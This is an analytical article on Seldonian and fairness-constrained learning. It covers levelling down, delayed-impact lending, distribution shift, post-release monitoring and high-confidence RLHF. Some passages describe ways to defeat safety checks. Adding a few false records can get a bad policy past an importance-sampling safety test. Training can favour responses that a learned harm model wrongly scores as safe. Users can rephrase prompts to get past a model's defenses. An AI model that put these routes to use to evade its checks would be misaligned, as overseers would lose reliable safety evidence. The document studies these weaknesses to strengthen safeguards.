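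Most fairness constraints limit a difference between groups, and an algorithm can shrink that difference by treating the worse-off group better or the better-off group worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues call it "levelling down" when a model treats the better-off group worse without helping the other group.

Suppose a system that predicts lung cancer identifies 90 percent of the white patients who will develop it but only 70 percent of the Black patients who will, and the hospital requires the two rates to be within 5 points of each other. Labeling more borderline Black patients as high-risk raises their rate to 80 percent, but the hospital can't accept any more false alarms, so a gap of 10 points remains. The system can still comply by labeling some borderline white patients as low-risk until it identifies only 85 percent of the white patients who will develop cancer. It then misses five more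 cancers among every 100 of these patients, and no Black patient benefits.

A constraint that measures only the gap between two cancer detection rates doesn't distinguish lowering the higher rate from raising the lower one. Rates of 85 and 80 percent give the same value of the constraint function g as rates of 90 and 85 percent, because both gaps are five points. A system that found no cancers at all would have an even lower g, because its gap would be zero.

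Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that maximizing accuracy under such a constraint favors leveling down. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the model was least certain, and both groups contain borderline cases. Raising one group's rate and lowering the other's therefore usually closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. They cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this strategy is optimal when the classifier's confidence scores are accurate for every group.

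Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran example code from Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they show, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the fall was avoidable. Sometimes a fall is unavoidable, as when a university has a fixed number of scholarships and can't give more to one group without giving fewer to the other. But in medical screening, a higher rate for one group of patients doesn't require a lower rate for another. Readers can't tell from the size of the gap alone who gained and who lost.

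Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for each group. In the cancer example, the hospital could use

g = 0.85 − (share of the group's future cancers that the system identifies),

with a separate constraint for each group. Worsening the predictions for white patients no longer helps the system to pass. This form also suits a Seldonian algorithm well, because each constraint involves a single rate instead of a difference between two. A system that labels everyone high-risk would satisfy both constraints, though, so the hospital would also need to limit false alarms.

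### Thresholds chosen without grounds

Even if the formula is right, the value of ε in it may be arbitrary. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that there is no objective rule for how much accuracy to give up for a higher detection rate, and there is none for choosing ε either.

With plenty of data, candidate selection tends to choose a model that comes close to the limit ε, as it did in the résumé problem, though users may think of ε as a worst case that the model will rarely approach. A lender who copies a limit of 20 points for equal opportunity might get a model with a gap of almost 20 points. Among 10,000 creditworthy women, that would mean nearly 2,000 more rejections than at the men's rate. Being 95 percent confident that the gap is within the limit doesn't show that a gap of that size is acceptable.

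### How a fair lending rule can lower credit scores

All the fairness constraints discussed so far compare people at the moment of the decision. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to them afterwards. In its main example, a bank lends to people above some credit score. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, so a loan can hurt the person who receives it.

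In the simulation, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank expects to profit only if that chance is above 80 percent. Suppose a smaller group has 100 members. Profit here is in multiples of what the bank earns from one repaid loan.

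| Chance of repaying | People | Average score change per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 60 | −60 | −2.0 |

A bank that only wants profit lends to the first 20 people, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the next 20 as well would raise the average by 12 points in total, the most possible. Each loan after that would lower the average.

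Now suppose a larger group has 900 members, 630 with a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest with a 40 percent chance. The bank would lend to 70 percent of this group. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group. Cutting the larger group's share to 20 percent would eliminate 450 profitable loans and cost the bank 225 units of profit. Raising the smaller group's share to 70 percent costs only 70 units, so the bank does that. It now lends to 30 people who will probably default, and the smaller group's average score falls by 6 points. If the two groups were the same size, the bank would lend to at most 40 percent of each, and the rule would not harm the smaller group.

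Liu and colleagues prove that, without a fairness rule, the bank never lowers a group's average score as long as it needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to benefit from it. With demographic parity or equal opportunity, the average can rise, stay the same or fall. Equal opportunity avoids harm in some cases where demographic parity causes it, but in the example above it would do more damage than demographic parity, because the bank would lend to about 78 of the 100 people. In other cases, equal opportunity leads the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

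They then simulated lending with 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone did not. When a default cost ten times as much, neither fairness rule lowered it. The scores and repayment rates came from data, but the simulation assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a rejection has no effect on a person's score.

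Fairness rules can still help the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues find that they help in a wider range of cases when the bank underestimates how likely the group is to repay and so lends too little to it. But to choose the right rule, a user must know how decisions change people's lives. Liu and colleagues point out that a bank with that knowledge could aim directly at raising the group's average score while limiting its own loss of profit.

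### Putting the delayed outcome into the constraint

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, introduced a Seldonian algorithm that doesn't need to know in advance how decisions affect people. ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness) learns this from records of what happened after earlier decisions. For a bank, each record contains

- the facts about the applicant, their group and whether they repaid;
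- the earlier model's prediction and the probability with which it made that prediction;
- a later measure of well-being, such as the applicant's savings rate two years afterwards.

The constraint for a group is

g(new model) = τ − (group's average later outcome under the new model),

where τ is the lowest average the user will accept. Setting τ to the average under the earlier model forbids making the group worse off than before. The user can add a constraint of the same form for each group.

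The records contain outcomes only under the earlier model, so ELF uses importance sampling to estimate outcomes under a new one. The rest of ELF follows the usual Seldonian design.

ELF makes the usual assumption that the earlier model had some chance of making every prediction the new one makes. It also assumes that a given prediction affects a given person the same way whichever model makes it. This second assumption could fail if a new model approved so many mortgages that house prices rose for everyone.

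Weber and colleagues set τ to the sample average under the earlier model and treat it as exact. The guarantee is therefore that the new model will do at least as well as τ, which may be lower than the earlier model's true average. The insulin algorithm avoids this problem by using confidence bounds for both the old and new policies.

They tested ELF on records of young people in foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care. Two constraints, one for Black youth and one for white youth, required that average later outcomes be no worse than under the earlier model, each with δ at 0.1. A third required accuracy of at least 75 percent. They compared ELF with ordinary logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with each of the five standard fairness definitions.

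In the main experiment, with 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a model that violated the delayed-outcome constraints. All the other methods violated the constraint for Black youth every time, and many also violated the one for white youth. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records and returned one 91 percent of the time with 4,096. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83 percent, compared with more than 90 percent for the others, and the difference shrank as the data grew. ELF was more likely to return no model when predictions had less influence on the later outcome, because the predictions' effect was harder to separate from noise.

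However, the later outcomes in this test were artificial. Weber and colleagues generated them by adding random noise, which differed by race, to a fixed benefit for anyone the model predicted would have a job. A positive prediction therefore helped everyone equally, whether or not it was correct. With these outcomes, each constraint in effect requires the new model to make positive predictions about as often as the earlier one did, or more often. The experiment shows that ELF can enforce such a constraint, but it doesn't include the problem Liu and colleagues identified, in which a positive decision harms some of the people who receive it.

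ELF also leaves the user to choose which outcome to measure and when. A savings rate after two years is a poor measure of how someone is doing if they stopped saving so they could pay for college. Waiting ten years might give a better measure, but the data would reflect conditions from ten years earlier.

### Does optimization make these errors worse?

An algorithm that looks for the most accurate model likely to pass may find one that does well because of what the formula omits. Mittelstadt and colleagues connect leveling down with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think gaps between groups are a useful warning sign but object to using them to choose models.

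The lending model is the clearest evidence for this concern. The bank could satisfy demographic parity without hurting anyone's credit score by lending to fewer people in the larger group. Instead, it makes harmful loans to the smaller group because that costs it less. If it were maximizing profit without the parity constraint, it wouldn't make those loans.

The subgroup experiments are weaker evidence, because Kearns and colleagues also found violations in classifiers trained without any fairness constraint. Their results show that constraints on single characteristics often fail to remove subgroup unfairness, but not that the search for a compliant model creates it.

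A harm that the constraint omits does not always become more common. In the diabetes simulation, high blood sugar became more common with one starting range of settings but less common with another. The search favors an omitted harm only when that harm makes the objective or the constraint easier to meet.

A simple model has fewer ways to satisfy the formula without meeting its intent, but simplicity isn't reliable protection. A classifier that can't infer people's groups can't lower one group's rate separately, but it may still reduce the difference between groups by performing worse for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which most fairness methods did this, lowering the average detection rate in every group.

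The safety margin in a Seldonian algorithm can lead to more leveling down. If the limit on a gap is 5 points and the safety test's margin is 3 points, a candidate needs a measured gap of at most 2 points to pass. If leveling down is the easiest way to shrink the gap, the margin causes more of it, especially when data are scarce.

A user can look for such problems in advance by asking what the easiest way to satisfy the formula is. The user can then check whether the algorithm took it by using the candidate data to compare the candidate with the current system on quantities that the constraint leaves out, such as each group's own detection rate. This comparison doesn't use up any held-out records.

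### What an explicit constraint makes possible

Defenders of the framework can reply that outsiders can inspect an explicit constraint. Someone reading a demographic parity formula can see that it covers sex but not race, or that 0.15 is a generous limit, but would learn much less from a penalty weight of 4.9. This is an advantage only if the user publishes the formula and somebody competent reads it. Even then, some errors are hard to see. A reader can't tell from the formula for a gap that the algorithm will narrow it by making the better-off group worse off, or from a column of costs that some patients couldn't get care.

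An explicit constraint is also easy to revise, although each revision requires new test data or a share of δ that the user set aside beforehand. When harm is delayed, a revision may come too late. If a bank discovers after two years that its loans lowered people's credit scores, it can correct the constraint for the next applicants, but the earlier borrowers still have the defaults on their records.

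Users can combine several constraints, such as a limit on the gap, a minimum rate for each group and a minimum for later outcomes. This works well for harms that somebody has identified, but the algorithm refuses more often, and some combinations are impossible to satisfy. A designer can sometimes cover a class of harms at once, as Luo and colleagues did with a limit that applies to every later use of a representation. But that limit covers only demographic parity between the groups the user named.

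Other methods suffer from the same errors. Liu and colleagues analyzed a bank that pays a penalty for unequal lending instead of obeying a strict rule, and reached the same qualitative conclusions as for the strict rule. As the penalty weight grows, the bank's decisions shift from simply maximizing profit towards those it would make under the strict rule. So misspecification is no reason to prefer penalties. However, a penalty method doesn't come with a guarantee that people might misread.

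### When a guarantee creates false confidence

The ELF experiment shows how such a misreading could happen. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm often returned models that had passed its test for demographic parity, equal opportunity or another standard definition. Judged by the artificial later outcomes, those models left Black youth worse off than the earlier model had. A user with a 95 percent guarantee of "fairness" would have had less reason to look for that harm than a user with no guarantee.

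Lowering δ does little to protect against a wrong formula. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the user's formula misses a serious harm. With δ at 0.05, the chance that either the formula or the test fails can be as high as 25 percent. Reducing δ to 0.01 lowers that maximum only to 21 percent and, for a 2 percent limit on harm, raises the number of harm-free test cases needed from 149 to 228. Keeping δ at 0.05 and halving the chance of a wrong formula would lower the maximum to 15 percent without any extra test cases.

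The framework also has no protection against bad intentions. Weber and colleagues note that an adversary could use their method to enforce bias instead of reducing it. How much a guarantee tells people therefore depends on how it is described. "Fair with 95 percent confidence" is less accurate than "the procedure has at most a 5 percent chance of returning a model whose approval rates for men and women differ by more than 15 points." A more accurate description would also include the approval rate for each group and a list of the groups that nobody checked.

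## Does the guarantee hold when the world differs from the data?

Even a well-chosen constraint can fail if the people a model is used on differ from the people in the records. The proof behind the safety test requires that the test cases be drawn independently from the population the model will be used on. Held-out data can't reveal a violation of this requirement because they come from the same source as the candidate data and have the same gaps.

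Suppose again that a user forbids any model that harms more than 2 percent of people, with δ at 0.05. A hospital's dosing model harms 5.5 percent of patients with kidney disease, who make up a tenth of the records, and 0.5 percent of everyone else. The average is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%.

In a typical test on 2,000 patients, 20 suffer harm. The exact upper bound is then about 1.5 percent, so the algorithm returns the model. The hospital shares it with a clinic where half the patients have kidney disease, and the average there is

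0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%.

The model is as safe for each kind of patient as before, but it now breaks the limit, as it would anywhere more than 30 percent of patients have kidney disease. A bigger test at the first hospital would only have measured the 1 percent more precisely.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose 600 test records come from 60 patients with ten visits each, and a patient who reacts badly does so at every visit. If no record shows harm, the exact bound for 600 cases is 0.5 percent. But the records contain only 60 independent cases, for which the bound is 4.9 percent.

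*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) sorts distribution shifts by what changes. The kidney example is a demographic shift, in which only the sizes of the groups change. In a covariate shift, people's characteristics change but still predict outcomes in the same way, as when a population becomes poorer. In a label shift, the outcome's frequency changes, as when a disease is more common in another region. A concept shift changes the relationship between characteristics and outcomes, as when patients become resistant to a drug. Most real shifts combine several of these.

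### Shifty: when the mix of groups changes

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, introduced Shifty, a group of Seldonian algorithms designed to keep their fairness guarantees when group proportions change. UMass Amherst gives the example of training a model on data from one city and using it in another with different demographics. The user needs only the proportions of the relevant groups in the second city, not individual records. These groups can differ from the ones the fairness constraint compares. For example, a lender could require fairness between men and women while the mix of ethnic groups changes.

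If the user knows the new proportions exactly, Shifty reweights the test records to match them. Each record's weight is its group's share in the new population divided by its share in the data. In the kidney example, patients with the disease get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The weighted average harm is 3 percent, so the algorithm would almost certainly refuse. Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. By the rule of thumb for importance sampling, 1,000 records with these weights give an estimate about as precise as 360 unweighted records would.

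If the user knows only a range for each proportion, Shifty searches those ranges for the mix that gives the highest bound, and returns the model only if that bound passes. Suppose the clinic expects between 10 and 25 percent of its patients to have kidney disease. The worst case is 25 percent, where the model harms 1.75 percent of patients. This is just within the limit, so a t-test bound would need about 16,000 test records to pass in a typical sample. With the share fixed at 10 percent, 600 records were enough for the exact bound.

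Within each group, everything else must stay the same, including people's characteristics and how these relate to outcomes. Suppose the clinic's kidney patients were sicker than the hospital's, and the model harmed 8 percent of them. If they made up 25 percent of the clinic's patients, the model would harm 2.4 percent of patients overall, and no reweighting of the hospital's records could reveal that rate.

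Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student records and the *Adult* census data. They found that it kept its fairness guarantees after demographic shifts, unlike existing methods, and that with enough data it was as accurate as the others. When Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) checked these results in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, they confirmed the finding on fairness but not the one on accuracy. They point out that Shifty and its competitors used different classifiers and search methods, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. They ran the original code with small adjustments, so a mistake in that code could have affected their results too.

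### Guarantees for any shift of limited size

A user who can't predict what will change may still be willing to set a limit on the size of the change. Suppose that no event's probability differs by more than d between the old population and the new one. Harm is an event, so its probability can rise by at most d, even if the shift is of a kind nobody anticipated.

The guarantee is loose because it has to cover the worst possible change of that size. In the kidney example, the share of patients with the disease rises from 10 to 50 percent, so d is at least 40 points. The general bound on harm is then 41 percent, while someone who knows that only the group sizes changed can calculate a figure of 3 percent. A model that harms 1 percent of people is guaranteed to stay within a 2 percent limit only if d is at most one point, and few populations change so little.

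*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) develops bounds of this kind for fairness, with a separate limit on the shift in each group. If a model's approval rates for men and women differ by 7 percentage points, and no event's probability changes by more than 2 points within either group, the gap can grow to at most 11 points. Chen and colleagues use US census records to show that a classifier trained to predict income from a state's 2014 data could become both less accurate and less fair on 2018 data. They also derive tighter bounds for covariate shift and label shift, where less of the distribution can change.

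Kang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with their certificates. When only the proportions of groups and outcomes could change, the certified worst-case loss was close to the true worst case. When anything could change, they described their certificates only as "non-trivial". Ruling out populations in which one group greatly outnumbers another made the certificates tighter.

All these methods require the user to decide how large a shift to guard against, which is difficult because the training data can't show how different a future population will be. If this limit is too small, the guarantee may not cover the shift that occurs, and if it is too large, the algorithm will reject almost every solution. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a medical model for which a fairness correction worked in the development setting but made fairness slightly worse in a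 new one. It concludes that models can be both fair and robust to such changes only under strong assumptions about the shift.

### Environments that keep changing

A patient's sensitivity to insulin may change over months, so a policy that was best last spring may not be best now. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Seldonian design to this problem. Its algorithm, SPIN, aims to ensure with probability at least 1 − α that a new policy will do at least as well as the current one at a chosen future time (α plays the role of δ).

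They first considered limiting how much the environment can change from one episode to the next, but a small change in each step can add up over a long sequence of decisions. Their bound on the resulting change in performance contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, changing the probabilities of what follows each decision by 0.01 can move a policy's performance by about half its possible range. They give an example in which performance changes by exactly as much as the bound allows, so a better proof couldn't make the bound smaller.

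SPIN instead assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend:

1. It uses importance sampling to estimate how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future.
3. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast by randomly flipping the signs of the curve's errors, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times.
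4. It adopts the candidate only if the lower bound on its future performance is above the upper bound for the current policy.

As usual, SPIN chooses the candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another.

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the user's interests changed with the seasons. They compared it with a similar algorithm that ignored the change and with a version that forecast the trend but had no safety test. The table shows how often each violated the safety constraint when the permitted rate was 5 percent.

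| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that ignores change | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The algorithm that ignored change did worst when change was slow, because its confidence bounds stayed narrow but were wrong. Fast change made its measurements vary so much that the bounds widened, and it usually kept the current policy. A user who assumes the world changes too slowly to matter may therefore face the most risk.

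SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded 5 percent at the two higher speeds, so it is quasi-Seldonian in practice. Its confidence bounds are exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and it reuses old test data in later tests so that it needs fewer records, which breaks their independence. It also improved the policy less than the other algorithm when nothing was changing. The smooth-trend assumption rules out sudden jumps, such as a robot losing a sensor. In a simulated diabetes treatment where the trend could break this assumption, SPIN still kept its failure rate near 5 percent.

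### False records

Incorrect records can also make the data misrepresent the population. For a yes-or-no harm, a few false records have a limited effect. Suppose a model causes 6 recorded harms in 600 test cases, which passes a 2 percent limit. If up to three of those cases might be harms recorded as harmless, the algorithm can count nine harms. The exact upper bound on the harm rate then becomes 2.6 percent, and the algorithm rejects the model.

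Importance sampling is much more fragile, because a single false record with a very large weight can outweigh many genuine ones. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how many false records are needed to get a bad policy through the safety test. They started with 1,500 genuine records from a diabetes simulation and a policy that performed about a third worse than the current one. With ordinary importance sampling and Hoeffding's bound, the bad policy passed after they added 49 false records, about 3 percent of the total. It passed after they added a single false record when the test used a common variant of importance sampling that rescales the weights.

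The variant isn't necessarily worse. Because it estimates performance more accurately, its bound for this policy was already close to the level needed to pass, so a small change was enough. The problem can also arise without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas note that a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce 49 bad records in a morning.

An algorithm called Panacea caps the weights so that no record can count too much. The user supplies an upper limit on the number of false records and chooses how much those records may inflate the bound. In the diabetes simulation, one false record was enough to defeat the rescaled version without Panacea. A strict setting raised that number to 65, but the loosest setting tested left it at one. Capping also reduces the influence of genuine records with large weights, which makes refusals more likely. In the experiments, Panacea was given the true number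 of false records, which a real user would have to guess, perhaps from known error rates in the software that processed the data.

### When the model changes its own population

A model can also cause the shift. Chen and colleagues give the example of people seeking loans who respond to a lender's model by changing the details it uses, or by no longer applying. Records from before the model's release contain none of these responses. SPIN doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that past decisions don't affect how the environment changes.

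Suppose a bank's model misses 1 of every 100 fraud attempts, and the limit is 2 percent. Criminals notice which kind of attempt succeeds and make three times as many attempts of that kind. The model now misses 3 of every 102 attempts, or 2.9 percent. The mix of attempts has shifted by less than two percentage points, but the entire shift is toward attempts the model misses. The general bounds seem too pessimistic for demographic changes, since people don't choose where to live based on a model's errors. They are much more realistic when people gain by finding those errors.

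A user can collect evidence about how people adapt to a model by first using it on a small, random share of cases and running a new safety test on the results. This evidence is incomplete, because criminals may not bother to adapt to a system that screens only 5 percent of transactions.

### Monitoring after release

No test before release can rule out every shift, so the user has to keep measuring harm afterwards. Repeating an ordinary test each month raises the chance of error, just as retrying after a refusal does. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each month, the chance of at least one over a year is 46 percent.

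Some tests stay valid however often the user checks the results. One such test keeps a running score that starts at 1. For a limit of 2 percent, the user can multiply the score by 1.5 after each harmed patient and by about 0.99 after each unharmed one. (These factors are 0.03/0.02 and 0.97/0.98, which suit detecting a 3 percent rate.) As long as the true rate is at most 2 percent, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The user can therefore check it after every patient and raise an alarm at 20. The confidence sequences that Thomas and colleagues suggest for repeated runs also stay valid however often the user checks them.

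If the model harms 3 percent of patients from the start, the alarm comes after about 1,400 patients on average, of whom about 42 have been harmed. At 6 percent, it comes after about 220 patients. Monitoring limits how long a violation lasts, but some patients must be harmed before it can detect one.

A long safe period can delay the alarm. After 5,000 patients with a harm rate of 1 percent, the score is close to zero. If the rate then rises to 3 percent, the alarm typically takes another 15,000 patients. The user can avoid this by starting a new score every month and dividing the 5 percent among the scores. With 50 scores, each gets 0.1 percent and raises an alarm when it reaches 1,000. A score that starts when the rate rises then raises the alarm after about 3,200 patients.

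This kind of monitoring keeps a model in use until there is strong evidence that it violates the limit on harm, even though the safety test before release requires strong evidence that the model is acceptable. A more cautious user could keep the model only while an upper confidence bound on recent harm stays below the limit. That would remove violating models sooner, but it would also remove many acceptable ones when recent data were scarce.

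Monitoring also depends on seeing outcomes, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Group sizes are visible immediately, so the clinic in the kidney example could raise an alarm as soon as more than 30 percent of its patients had the disease. This check would miss a concept shift, in which the patients look the same but respond differently to treatment.

After an alarm, the user needs a safe fallback, but the change that made the new model unsafe may also have affected the old one, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The user should therefore monitor the old model too, for example by continuing to use it on a small random share of cases.

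## Does it work for large language models?

Developers commonly turn a language model into a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns from their choices to score any response. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which conflict when somebody asks for help with something dangerous. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm and trains a separate scoring model on each. It maximizes the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score within a limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for harm from the helpfulness score and adjusts the penalty weight λ during training.

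Users of Safe RLHF don't have to guess λ, but the method doesn't guarantee that the finished model will stay within the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, published in June 2025 by Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier and colleagues, adds a Seldonian safety test. They call the result high-confidence RLHF, or HC-RLHF.

### How HC-RLHF works

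The user chooses a threshold ε for the average harm score and a tolerance δ. (The paper writes τ for the threshold.) The method then has five steps:

1. It trains a helpfulness model and a harm model on human comparisons. The harm model learns from pairs in which people marked the more harmful response. If one response scores a point higher than another, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person would call it the more harmful one. A difference of four points means 98 percent.
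2. It divides a set of prompts into a part for candidate selection and a held-out part.
3. On the first part, it trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping (average harm score) + K × (standard deviation of the harm scores) at or below ε. Because K is positive, this is deliberately stricter than the user's limit.
4. The trained model responds to the held-out prompts, the harm model scores the responses, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average score.
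5. If the bound is at most ε, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports No Solution Found.

HC-RLHF's harm model can score responses no one has seen, so it doesn't need the importance sampling that the insulin algorithm used to estimate the effects of untried doses. This makes the test much simpler, but it also makes the guarantee depend on the harm model.

The formula for K is

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

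where B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t is about 1.3 when δ is 0.1. The second term doubles the margin that the safety test will use, as QNDLR does. The first term is much larger. In the main experiments there were 4,000 held-out prompts, and four processors together produced 128 responses at each step. If B is 128, K is about 0.5, while the test itself needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A model that meets the training limit will therefore almost always pass the test.

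The published pseudocode mistakenly compares the confidence bound with zero instead of ε, so with ε at −9 it would return a model whose harm score averaged −1. The proof has the same error, because it treats the average harm score as equal to g, which is true only when ε is zero. Subtracting ε from every score corrects both.

### What the experiments found

The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and a Qwen 2 model with 1.5 billion.

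HC-RLHF's failure rate was measured over 30 runs on the smallest model, with ε set to 0 and δ to 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training records resampled from the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test and also met the safety constraint on a large separate set of prompts.

Thirty trials without a failure are weak evidence that the true failure rate is below the permitted 10 percent. Even if the trials were independent, a true rate as high as 9.5 percent would be consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence. The resampled data sets also share many records, so the trials contain less information than 30 fresh ones would. More importantly, the algorithm never refused to return a model, so the results would have been the same without the safety test. They show that pessimistic training can meet this limit, but not that the test stops a bad model.

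The second experiment tried stricter limits on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 held out. Each method produced one model for each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). The HC-RLHF models met all five, while the Safe RLHF models failed at −9 and −12. This result is plausible because an algorithm that aims exactly at a limit can be expected to miss it often, but the HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that one trial per limit is too few to estimate a failure rate. It would also have been useful to train Safe RLHF with a stricter limit than the user requires, such as −12 when the requirement is −9, to test whether HC-RLHF's way of building in a margin is better than simply tightening the limit.

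The researchers also asked another language model to compare responses from the two methods. The paper calls this judge GPT-4, but its appendix identifies it as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the HC-RLHF response, called a tie, or preferred the Safe RLHF response.

| What the judge compared | Llama 3.2 (win / tie / loss) | Qwen 2.5 (win / tie / loss) |
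|---|---|---|
| Overall quality on safety-related prompts | 28% / 55% / 17% | 35% / 45% / 20% |
| Helpfulness on 100 test prompts | 55% / 15% / 30% | 57% / 14% / 29% |
| Harmlessness on 100 test prompts | 46% / 25% / 29% | 49% / 18% / 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is too large to be due to a lucky choice of prompts, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about one time in 15.

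HC-RLHF's greater helpfulness is surprising, because a stricter limit on harm leaves fewer acceptable models to choose from and so can't raise the highest helpfulness score that training could reach. The gain must come from something else, possibly the optimization method. HC-RLHF uses a variant of an algorithm called REINFORCE, whereas Safe RLHF was designed around another algorithm, PPO. If the Safe RLHF models in this comparison were trained with PPO, the choice of algorithm, rather than the safety constraints, may explain part of the difference.

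### What the test certifies

The safety claim for a returned model covers only its average harm score over prompts like those in the data. Suppose 99 of every 100 responses score −10 and the other scores +20. The average is −9.7, so this model complies with a limit of −9. A model whose responses all score −8 violates that limit, even though it never produces anything as harmful as the +20 response. The pessimistic training limit discourages such outliers a little, because they increase the standard deviation, but the safety test doesn't check for them. The t-test is also least reliable when severe scores are too rare to show up in the sample.

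A designer could fix part of this without collecting more data by limiting the share of harmful responses instead of the average score. If 40 of the 4,000 held-out responses were harmful, the exact binomial upper bound on that share, with δ at 0.1, would be 1.2 percent. The user could also set a separate limit for severe harm. If none of the 4,000 responses were severely harmful, the bound would be about 1 in 1,700. A chatbot that answers a million prompts a day could stay within that bound while producing nearly 600 severely harmful responses.

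The threshold is also hard to interpret. The harm model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every score, or a different amount for each prompt, would fit the human choices equally well. What a score of zero means therefore depends on incidental details of how the harm model was set up and trained. Safe RLHF addresses this by adding training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. A user who sets ε to −9 therefore can't judge in familiar units whether that limit is strict, although familiar units were a main argument for choosing ε instead of λ. Comparing pairs lets people without training easily say what they consider harmful, but as with the cancer tests, it doesn't show how much harm they would accept.

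The test can't detect errors in the harm model because it relies on that model's scores. If the harm model gives low scores to confident but dangerous medical advice, it will do so on the held-out prompts too. Training can make this problem worse. The HC-RLHF paper notes that models trained too hard against a learned helpfulness score can get higher scores while their responses deteriorate. The same could happen with a learned harm score, because training favors responses that the harm model wrongly scores as safe. The harm model rated at least 97 percent of the HC-RLHF models' responses as safe, but training had used the same harm model.

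People could check a random sample of the responses that the harm model scored as safe. If they examined 300 and found none harmful, they could be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of such responses were harmful. A developer could afford this check, and it would connect the certificate to human judgment. Reviewers can also miss harm, though, especially in technical subjects.

The guarantee also covers only prompts from the same source as the data. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that harmful requests may become more common after release, or users may rephrase them to get past a model's defenses. People looking for a weakness will send more of the prompts on which the model fails, just as criminals adapt to a fraud model.

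### Other ways to constrain training

Later methods have mostly changed the training step. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD, a method that aims to reduce rare severe harms directly. RAD ranks a sample of the new model's responses from least to most harmful, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists position by position. The new model must improve on the starting model by a set amount in total, and the user can give more weight to the most harmful responses.

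They tested RAD on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training each version three times. The starting model's average harm score was about zero, and the harm model scored 55 percent of its responses as safe. Safe RLHF raised that to 93 percent, so about 7 percent of responses still counted as harmful even though the limit on the average score was −10, far below zero. The best version of RAD, which used only the most harmful end of the list, reached 97 percent but was less helpful than Safe RLHF. Two of the seven versions of RAD were less safe than Safe RLHF, at 92 and 88 percent.

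RAD's constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any position that gets worse, so a model can satisfy it even if its most harmful responses become more harmful. Suppose the limit requires a total improvement of 10 points and all positions count equally. A model can pass by improving 99 percent of the list by 11 points while the most harmful 1 percent gets 50 points worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect these reversals to shrink towards zero during training, and giving more weight to the harmful end makes them less likely. But RAD has no held-out test to detect them, so it doesn't offer a Seldonian guarantee. A designer could add one by training with RAD and then testing the share of severely harmful responses.

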